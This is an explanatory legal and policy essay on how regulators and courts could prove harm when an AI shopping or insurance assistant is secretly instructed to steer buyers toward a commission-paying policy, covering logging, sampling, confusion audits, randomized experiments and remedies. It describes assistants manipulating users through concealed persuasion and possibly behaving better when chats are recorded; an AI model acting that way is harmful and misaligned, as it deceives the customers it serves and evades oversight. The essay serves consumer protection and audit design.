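However, the Directive compensates only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner didn't use professionally. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss, which is money lost without any of these other kinds of harm. Product liability developed to deal with things like exploding bottles and faulty brakes, while contract and consumer law deal with bad bargains, such as paying €14 too much for a working insurance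 policy.

The exclusion matters for large losses too. An assistant that steers a traveller with a heart condition to a policy that doesn't cover that condition doesn't cause the heart attack, however large the hospital bill. The grieving man who spent €11,000 on calls to a companion chatbot is closer to having a claim under the Directive. If he could show that a defect in the chatbot made him clinically depressed, he could claim for the illness and resulting losses, such as the cost of treatment. The call charges would still be hard to recover under this law unless they resulted from the illness.

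The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, with its own disclosure rules and presumptions for claims based on fault. It could have helped people claim for financial loss in countries whose law compensates it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Is mandatory logging worth the loss of privacy?

A law could require operators to keep every commercial conversation. That would make steering much easier to prove, but it would also create an archive of people's illnesses, debts and family plans to police overpayments of €14. The dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows that such an archive can be used for other purposes. Newspapers' lawyers received twenty million conversations in a case that had nothing to do with most of the people who wrote them. Removing names helps, but someone who describes a rare disease and a trip to a particular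 wedding may still be recognisable.

The least burdensome duty would require operators to keep dated copies of their assistants' instructions, the model version, the ranking rules and the commission terms. This would involve no personal data, so it's hard to think of a good privacy objection, and a company that manages its software properly will already have most of it. Trade secrets are a fair concern, but a court can restrict who sees them.

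The conversation could stay with the user. The operator would send each user a digitally signed transcript and keep either nothing or only a short code computed from the text. If the user later produced the transcript, anyone could check that neither side had altered it. This would work well for a user who wants their money back but would help a regulator much less, because people who don't notice steering have no reason to come forward, and many would lose the file.

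For a regulator, a sealed random sample seems more promising. The operator would encrypt a small share of conversations, an independent body would hold the key, and only a court or authority could have them opened. The sample needn't be large. Cochran's formula, which the parties in the ChatGPT and Anthropic cases also discussed, gives the number of records needed to estimate a proportion:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

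Here *p* is the expected proportion, *e* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Assuming *p* = 0.5, which requires the largest sample, estimating the proportion to within 3 percentage points takes 1,068 conversations. For an assistant with 100,000 buyers, that is about one conversation per hundred buyers. An operator's standing instruction to warn only about policy B should leave traces in far more than 3% of relevant chats. Copyright claimants need much bigger samples because they may be looking for something rare. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, 20 million conversations would contain only about 200 examples.

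The formula assumes a random sample. Chats would have to be selected after they ended and outside the operator's control, or the assistant could behave better whenever a chat was going to be kept. The operator would also have to be prevented from replacing missing chats with others, as the publishers accuse OpenAI of doing. A one-in-a-hundred sample would almost never contain the chat that a particular user complains about, so it can't replace the user's own copy.

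For ordinary shopping, keeping dated copies of the AI's instructions and a small sealed sample of chats would probably give regulators most of what full logging could, with much less loss of privacy. Full records are easier to justify where one conversation can do lasting damage, and the rules for investment firms are already based on that assumption. A companion chatbot that sells calls by the minute is a harder case, because its users may have the most to lose both from steering and from having their messages read.

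## Proving harm when no transcript exists: a worked case

The operator in the insurance example kept no transcripts, and nobody who overpaid by €14 has complained. The regulator can't read what the assistant told people, but it can still measure the assistant's effect on them. How much that measurement helps depends on what the regulator or a customer has to prove.

### What each law requires

| Law | Effect to prove | On whom | Who can act, and for what |
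| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Act, deception | A likely false belief on a point that matters to the choice | A significant minority of reasonable consumers | The FTC, mainly for orders to stop |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Consumers as a group, so small losses add up | The FTC, mainly for orders to stop |
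| US state consumer laws | Often similar, plus a loss caused by the practice if a consumer wants money | The person or class that sues | State officials and, in most states, consumers |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A likely change in a decision, except for blacklisted practices | The average consumer | Authorities for orders and fines, consumer organisations for orders, and consumers for compensation |
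| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deception, manipulation or another material distortion of choice | Users of an online platform | Authorities for orders and fines, and users for compensation |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | A changed decision and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | A person or group, though the Commission wants a significant effect on each individual | Authorities for orders and fines |

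FTC deception cases need the least evidence of harm because the law infers harm. According to the legal text *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, if a misleading practice is material, injury is likely because consumers would probably have chosen differently without the deception.

Getting money back is harder. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC can't get refunds through its quickest route to court. The slower route requires it to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In refund cases, federal courts have presumed that buyers relied on a material misrepresentation if the company spread it widely. An operator whose assistant words every answer differently could argue that it never spread any one statement widely.

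*Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018), a report for Australia's financial regulator, points out that consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but that most US states have similar statutes and most of those let consumers sue. In the EU, a consumer organisation can bring a representative action and ask for an order to stop the practice without showing that anyone lost money. If it wants compensation, it has to show that the people it represents suffered harm, and national law largely decides how.

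An order to stop a practice therefore depends on its likely effect on people in general, while compensation depends on how it affected a particular person.

### Testing customers instead of messages

Lawyers usually prove deception by examining a message. A judge reads the advertisement, an expert analyses it, or researchers show it to one group of people and a corrected version to another. In *Deception by Design* (2020), the law professor Lauren Willis argued that personalised selling defeats all these methods.

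Companies can use software to produce thousands of versions of a sales page and aim each one at the people most likely to respond, at the moment they are most likely to. Nobody can recruit test subjects who match those people or recreate that moment in a courtroom, and there are too many versions to examine. Investigators may also find no incriminating memo, because a system that maximises profit can learn to deceive people without anyone at the company wanting it to.

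Willis wrote before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots are an extreme case of her argument because every conversation is a new version. But one of her reasons is now weaker. She thought testing even a representative sample of versions would be impractical, but software can now run an assistant thousands of times and sort the answers, much as Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to code the conversations in their book-buying experiment. Finding test subjects who match the real users is still hard.

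Her solution is to test what customers understand, so that nobody has to find the sentence that misled a particular buyer. If people bought something while holding a false belief about an important fact, courts should presume that the company that profited caused the belief. The company could rebut this by showing that the belief came from an independent source. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused the confusion.

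Willis and colleagues describe a "confusion audit" and a "confusion cap". In the audit, independent experts test a random sample of a company's actual customers on key facts, such as costs and the limits of what they bought. The cap sets the share of customers who may get those facts wrong before the company is liable. In the insurance example, the experts would ask people who bought policy A whether it covers more than B, whether it pays claims faster, and whether anyone earned a commission on the sale.

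Some US rules already work this way. Drug companies must show that ordinary customers understand a medicine's dosing directions before selling it widely without a prescription. An investment adviser with a conflict of interest must make sure the client understands it, and providing a document the client doesn't follow is not enough. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against a mortgage lender that had let borrowers think its affiliate was an independent service provider. The affiliate charged markups of up to 900%. The Bureau treated the false impression as deceptive and the profit from it as unfair.

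A confusion audit would probably catch version one, in which the assistant warns about slow claims only for policy B. It might catch version two, the lopsided description, if buyers of A don't know that B offers equal cover. Willis and colleagues read US unfairness law as covering missing knowledge as well as false beliefs. But a buyer who knows all the facts and has come to like A more would pass the audit. Willis leaves aside manipulation without deception because society hasn't agreed where persuasion becomes unfair.

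### The case against shifting the burden

Willis's presumption could make companies responsible for mistakes they didn't cause. A traveller may have heard from a relative that cheap insurers pay late, and an operator without transcripts could hardly prove where each customer got the idea. An audit can reduce this problem by also questioning people who bought the same policies without the assistant. If 15% of them think A pays faster, and 40% of the assistant's customers do, the operator must explain a gap of 25 percentage points. Part of that gap might still come from differences between people who use assistants and people who don't.

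Sayyed objects to presumptions in the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy. He wants the agency to establish what companies claim, what consumers expect and whether hidden steering happens, perhaps by ordering companies to answer questions. His objection is much stronger against a rule that would make an operator prove its innocence merely because it deleted its chats than against Willis's presumption, which applies only after someone has proved that customers hold a false belief about something material.

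Other scholars doubt that regulators need new tools. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, argues that existing consumer law almost certainly covers the worst dark patterns, and that regulators should otherwise let the market develop. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, calls personalised selling "often a win-win" because sellers can offer people things that suit them. A confusion audit fits these views better than a list of banned techniques, because a company whose customers understand what they bought would pass, however it sold the product.

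Users might also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an earlier study in which most of 23 models, gently nudged by their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A short request from the user removed most of the effect. But users have to suspect steering before they think to make such a request, and most people in the book-buying experiment noticed nothing. Willis doubts that consumers can rely on their own technology. "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win," she says in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*.

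A reasonable compromise would shift the burden only after an audit finds more confusion among the assistant's customers than among comparable buyers. The operator, which controls the assistant, would then have to explain the difference.

### The regulator's experiment

An audit measures beliefs, but the regulator also needs to know whether the assistant changes what people buy. Suppose the regulator obtains the operator's assistant and recruits 1,000 people who plan to travel. It gives each of them €62 to buy either policy A for €62 or policy B for €48. Anyone who buys B keeps the remaining €14, so the difference in price is real money to them.

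The regulator randomly assigns half of the participants to use the assistant as the operator runs it. The other half use the same model with the same two policies, but without the instruction to favour the policy that pays commission. Afterwards, everyone answers questions about cover, claims and who pays the operator, because showing that the instruction changed people's choices does not by itself prove deception.

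| | With the commission instruction | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Bought A | 225 (45%) | 100 (20%) |
| Bought B | 275 (55%) | 400 (80%) |

The instruction raised A's share by 25 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from one sample to another, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500), or about 2.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 25, from about 19 to 31 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

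If the assistant has 100,000 real users who respond in the same way, 45,000 of them buy A. About 20,000 would have bought it anyway, so the instruction steered the other 25,000, who together overpaid by €350,000. The interval for that total is roughly €270,000 to €430,000. The regulator can calculate these figures without reading any customer's conversation.

### From the group to one buyer

Now suppose that one of the 45,000 buyers of A wants her €14 back. She has to show that the instruction probably changed her own choice. The excess fraction estimates how likely that is:

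Excess fraction = (share with steering − share without) / share with steering

Here it is (45 − 20) / 45, or 56%. Out of every 45 people who bought A, 25 would otherwise have bought B. If nothing else is known about her, she was more likely than not one of those 25, which is the usual standard of proof in American civil cases. Courts there have used similar arithmetic in drug and chemical cases, where evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness can help show that the exposure caused a particular person's illness.

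The experiment settles the question for the group but leaves some doubt about her, because the 95% interval for the excess fraction runs from about 46% to 64%, which extends slightly below 50%. If the two shares stayed the same, the regulator would need about 2,900 participants to raise the lower end to 50%.

The excess fraction exceeds one half only if steering more than doubles the product's share, which can be impossible for a popular product. If 50% of users would have bought A anyway, then even if the assistant persuaded everyone else to buy it, the excess fraction would be (100 − 50) / 100, or exactly 50%, and no buyer could show that steering was the more likely cause.

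The book-buying experiment shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. The table gives the excess fraction for each kind of persuasion against three possible baselines.

| Baseline (share choosing a sponsored book) | Open persuasion (61.2%) | Labelled persuasion (55.5%) | Concealed persuasion (40.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search placement (22.4%) | 63% | 60% | 45% |
| Chat placement (26.8%) | 56% | 52% | 34% |
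| Random choice (20%) | 67% | 64% | 51% |

Compared with search placement, someone who chose a sponsored book was probably steered if the persuasion was open, but probably not if it was concealed. About 164 of the 403 people in the concealed-persuasion group chose a sponsored book, when search placement would have led about 90 to do so. Concealed persuasion therefore changed the choices of about 74 people, fewer than half of the 164, and nobody can tell which ones. An operator that steers gently can affect thousands of customers this way without any one of them being able to prove it.

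The right baseline depends on what the law forbids. Chat placement isolates the effect of persuasion, because the assistant still listed the sponsored book first. Random choice also removes the advantage of being listed first, so it suits a law that also prohibits undisclosed paid ranking. Comparing against search placement instead measures the effect of replacing a search page with a persuasive chatbot.

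If the only wrong is hiding the payment, the lawful alternative is labelled persuasion, in which the assistant discloses the payment and persuades just as hard. Measured against that baseline, open persuasion has an excess fraction of only 9%, and the difference could be chance. The fraction for concealed persuasion is below zero, because it sold fewer sponsored books than labelled persuasion did. An operator will ask for this baseline, so a regulator that wants to show an effect should challenge the instruction to steer as well as the missing notice.

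### What the calculation assumes

The 25 points are a net figure. If the sales talk put some people off A, it must have won over more than 25 in every 100 to leave the same difference. For example, if it put off five, it won over 30, and so steered 30 / 45, or 67%, of A's buyers. So 56% is a minimum, as long as the two groups were otherwise alike.

It is also an average, so evidence about a particular buyer can move her case above or below the 50% line. A buyer whose emails show that she was looking for the cheapest policy is more likely to have changed her mind because of the assistant than one who has bought A every summer for ten years.

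The €350,000 figure is based on the assumption that everyone the assistant steered would otherwise have bought B from the same shop. Some real users might have bought nothing or found a third policy for €40.

The calculation's most important assumption is that real users respond as the recruits did. Suppose they are more careful and the true effect is half as large, so that 32.5% buy A instead of 45%. The total loss would still come to €175,000, but the excess fraction would fall to 38%. The finding about the group therefore holds even if the experiment overstated the effect twofold, but the finding about one buyer does not.

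### What counts as a loss

A changed choice is not necessarily a loss. Most people who kept their book in Salvi and colleagues' experiment stood by it after learning about the sponsorship. Chatbot users also rated the experience more highly than search-page users. The operator of the insurance assistant could probably produce similarly positive reviews from people who bought A. But their satisfaction is weak evidence that they knew what they were paying for, and Willis and colleagues warn that people judge their own understanding poorly.

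The price difference is the easiest measure of harm to defend when two products are the same. Even a buyer who is happy with A has paid €14 more than she would have paid for B. The measure fails when the products differ, because a more expensive policy may be worth the money to some people.

Worse fit is then the better measure. The regulator could give participants a neutral comparison after they buy and ask them to choose again, or check how often the policies they chose meet needs they stated beforehand. For a traveller with a heart condition, whether the policy covers it matters far more than €14. However, someone has to write the neutral comparison, and the operator will dispute its contents.

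If A and B had the same price and the same cover, neither measure would show a loss. Many people would still object to an adviser that secretly worked for someone else, because it took away part of their say in the decision. That loss of autonomy is a good reason to order an operator to stop, but it has no market price, so a court would have little basis for choosing a sum.

Using regret after disclosure to measure harm relies on customers' own judgment. In the book-buying experiment, a few people swapped their book for cash after the disclosure. Regret can understate harm, because people defend choices they have made, or overstate it, because they may give up a good product out of annoyance. The cash offer was also a crude measure of regret. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when Salvi and colleagues offered $2 instead of $1, although the books cost $7.40 on average.

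The price difference between the two insurance policies should be the main measure of harm, because the cover is identical. Regret is more useful as a check on whether buyers care about the commission once they know about it.

### What audits of deployed assistants have found

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called a product the "best" in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

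A first-person endorsement could make advice seem more independent than it is, but the audit doesn't show that anyone paid for the recommendations. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the marketing software company SE Ranking, found ads on 26% of 50,006 commercial queries. In 96% of placements, ChatGPT didn't cite the advertiser as a source. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of its answers, but it is weak evidence because an assistant can recommend a company without citing its website.

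Earlier audits covered other behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to delusional users, and they mention a 2025 audit that tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for bias against dialects. None of these outside auditors could switch a commission on and off, as a regulator would need to do to show that payment changes advice.

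Steering may also come from outside the assistant. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertising to AI agents through the tools the agents use. An assistant could fetch biased product information this way even if its operator's instructions are neutral.

### Why a test may not match real conversations

The most convenient way to test a model is to send it questions automatically through its API, but the results may not apply to the product consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and API moments apart and found that the two had only 12% of their cited web domains in common. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a similar problem with standard performance tests.

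Investigators can't fix this with a simple correction. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour had reversed. A regulator that tests an insurance assistant in December may therefore learn little about what the assistant told people in June, unless the operator can supply the earlier model and instructions.

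An assistant's memory of a user also changes its answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in tests without memory of a user, but only 35% in people's own accounts. An assistant that remembers a user's fear of paperwork may steer that user much more effectively than it steers a stranger.

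Answers also vary at random. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, only about 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The real overlap is somewhat higher, because the answers sometimes named the same product differently. This variation makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct what one customer read by asking the question again. It matters much less in the regulator's experiment, where each participant has a separate conversation and the variation averages out.

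Recruited participants know they are in a study, so they may behave differently from customers, for example by reading more carefully than someone booking a holiday late at night. Willis and colleagues describe a test in which a new disclosure form helped people understand a mortgage in a quiet room, but the improvement disappeared when the experimenter made small talk. A chatty assistant could plausibly have the same effect.

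The best way to address most of these problems is to run the experiment on real users. A court or authority could order the operator to switch off the commission instruction for a random tenth of its customers for a month, then compare what the two groups buy. Customers would use their own accounts, memories and money, and the operator would need to report only sales totals. Companies already run such comparisons to improve sales. Because the operator would know about the test, an independent expert would have to check that the operator changed nothing else.

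### How much proof each remedy should need

Evidence about the group should be enough for an order to stop. The regulator should show that the instruction changes choices, with an interval that excludes zero, and that it does so through something the law prohibits, such as a false belief about claims. It should not have to prove that anyone lost money. The best argument against this standard is that a statistical difference is a weak reason to restrict what a company may say. Almost any change in wording slightly increases sales of something, and an authority that tested 20 harmless instructions would expect about one "significant" result by chance. Publishing the plan in advance and repeating the test would deal with chance, but only the requirement to show a false belief or another legal wrong protects ordinary salesmanship.

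A fine punishes past conduct, so the authority should also have to show that the assistant behaved this way at the time, and that the operator knew or should have known. Dated instructions and internal sales tests would be the natural evidence. If the operator can't produce its own instructions from that time, the authority should be able to presume that the current ones applied then, because keeping them costs little and doesn't expose anyone's private life. To give the operator the benefit of the doubt, the authority could calculate the harm from the low end of the interval, about €270,000.

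But such a fine might not deter anyone. If A paid a commission of €20 per sale, the 25,000 extra sales would have earned the operator €500,000. The authority could base the fine on the extra commission instead, but the fine would then exceed the harm the authority had proved. To apply the AI Act's manipulation ban, the authority would also need evidence of significant harm, which an experiment about €14 can't provide.

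Compensation is the hardest case. If courts treat an excess fraction above 50% as proof for every buyer, all 45,000 buyers of A receive €14 and the operator pays €630,000, although the steering cost buyers an estimated €350,000. Under the same rule, nobody receives anything if the fraction is 45%, as with concealed persuasion in the book-buying experiment. For small and similar losses, it would be more accurate to pay each buyer in proportion to the probability that the assistant steered them. At 56%, each would get €7.78, and the total would match the estimated loss.

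The objection is serious. Proportional payments would go to 20,000 people who lost nothing and would underpay the 25,000 who lost money. Civil courts exist to compensate people who prove an injury, and this looks more like a fine that the operator pays to its customers. A legislature would probably have to authorise it. But the usual rule lets a careful operator keep the whole €350,000, so for losses this small, rough payments seem better than none.

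Claims for large losses should require individual proof. A traveller with an uncovered hospital bill should be able to start from the group result and add her own evidence, such as her medical history, what she told the assistant and any policies she had looked at before. The best argument against this requirement is that she may have nothing to add, because the operator deleted the conversation, which was the only record of what she told the assistant.
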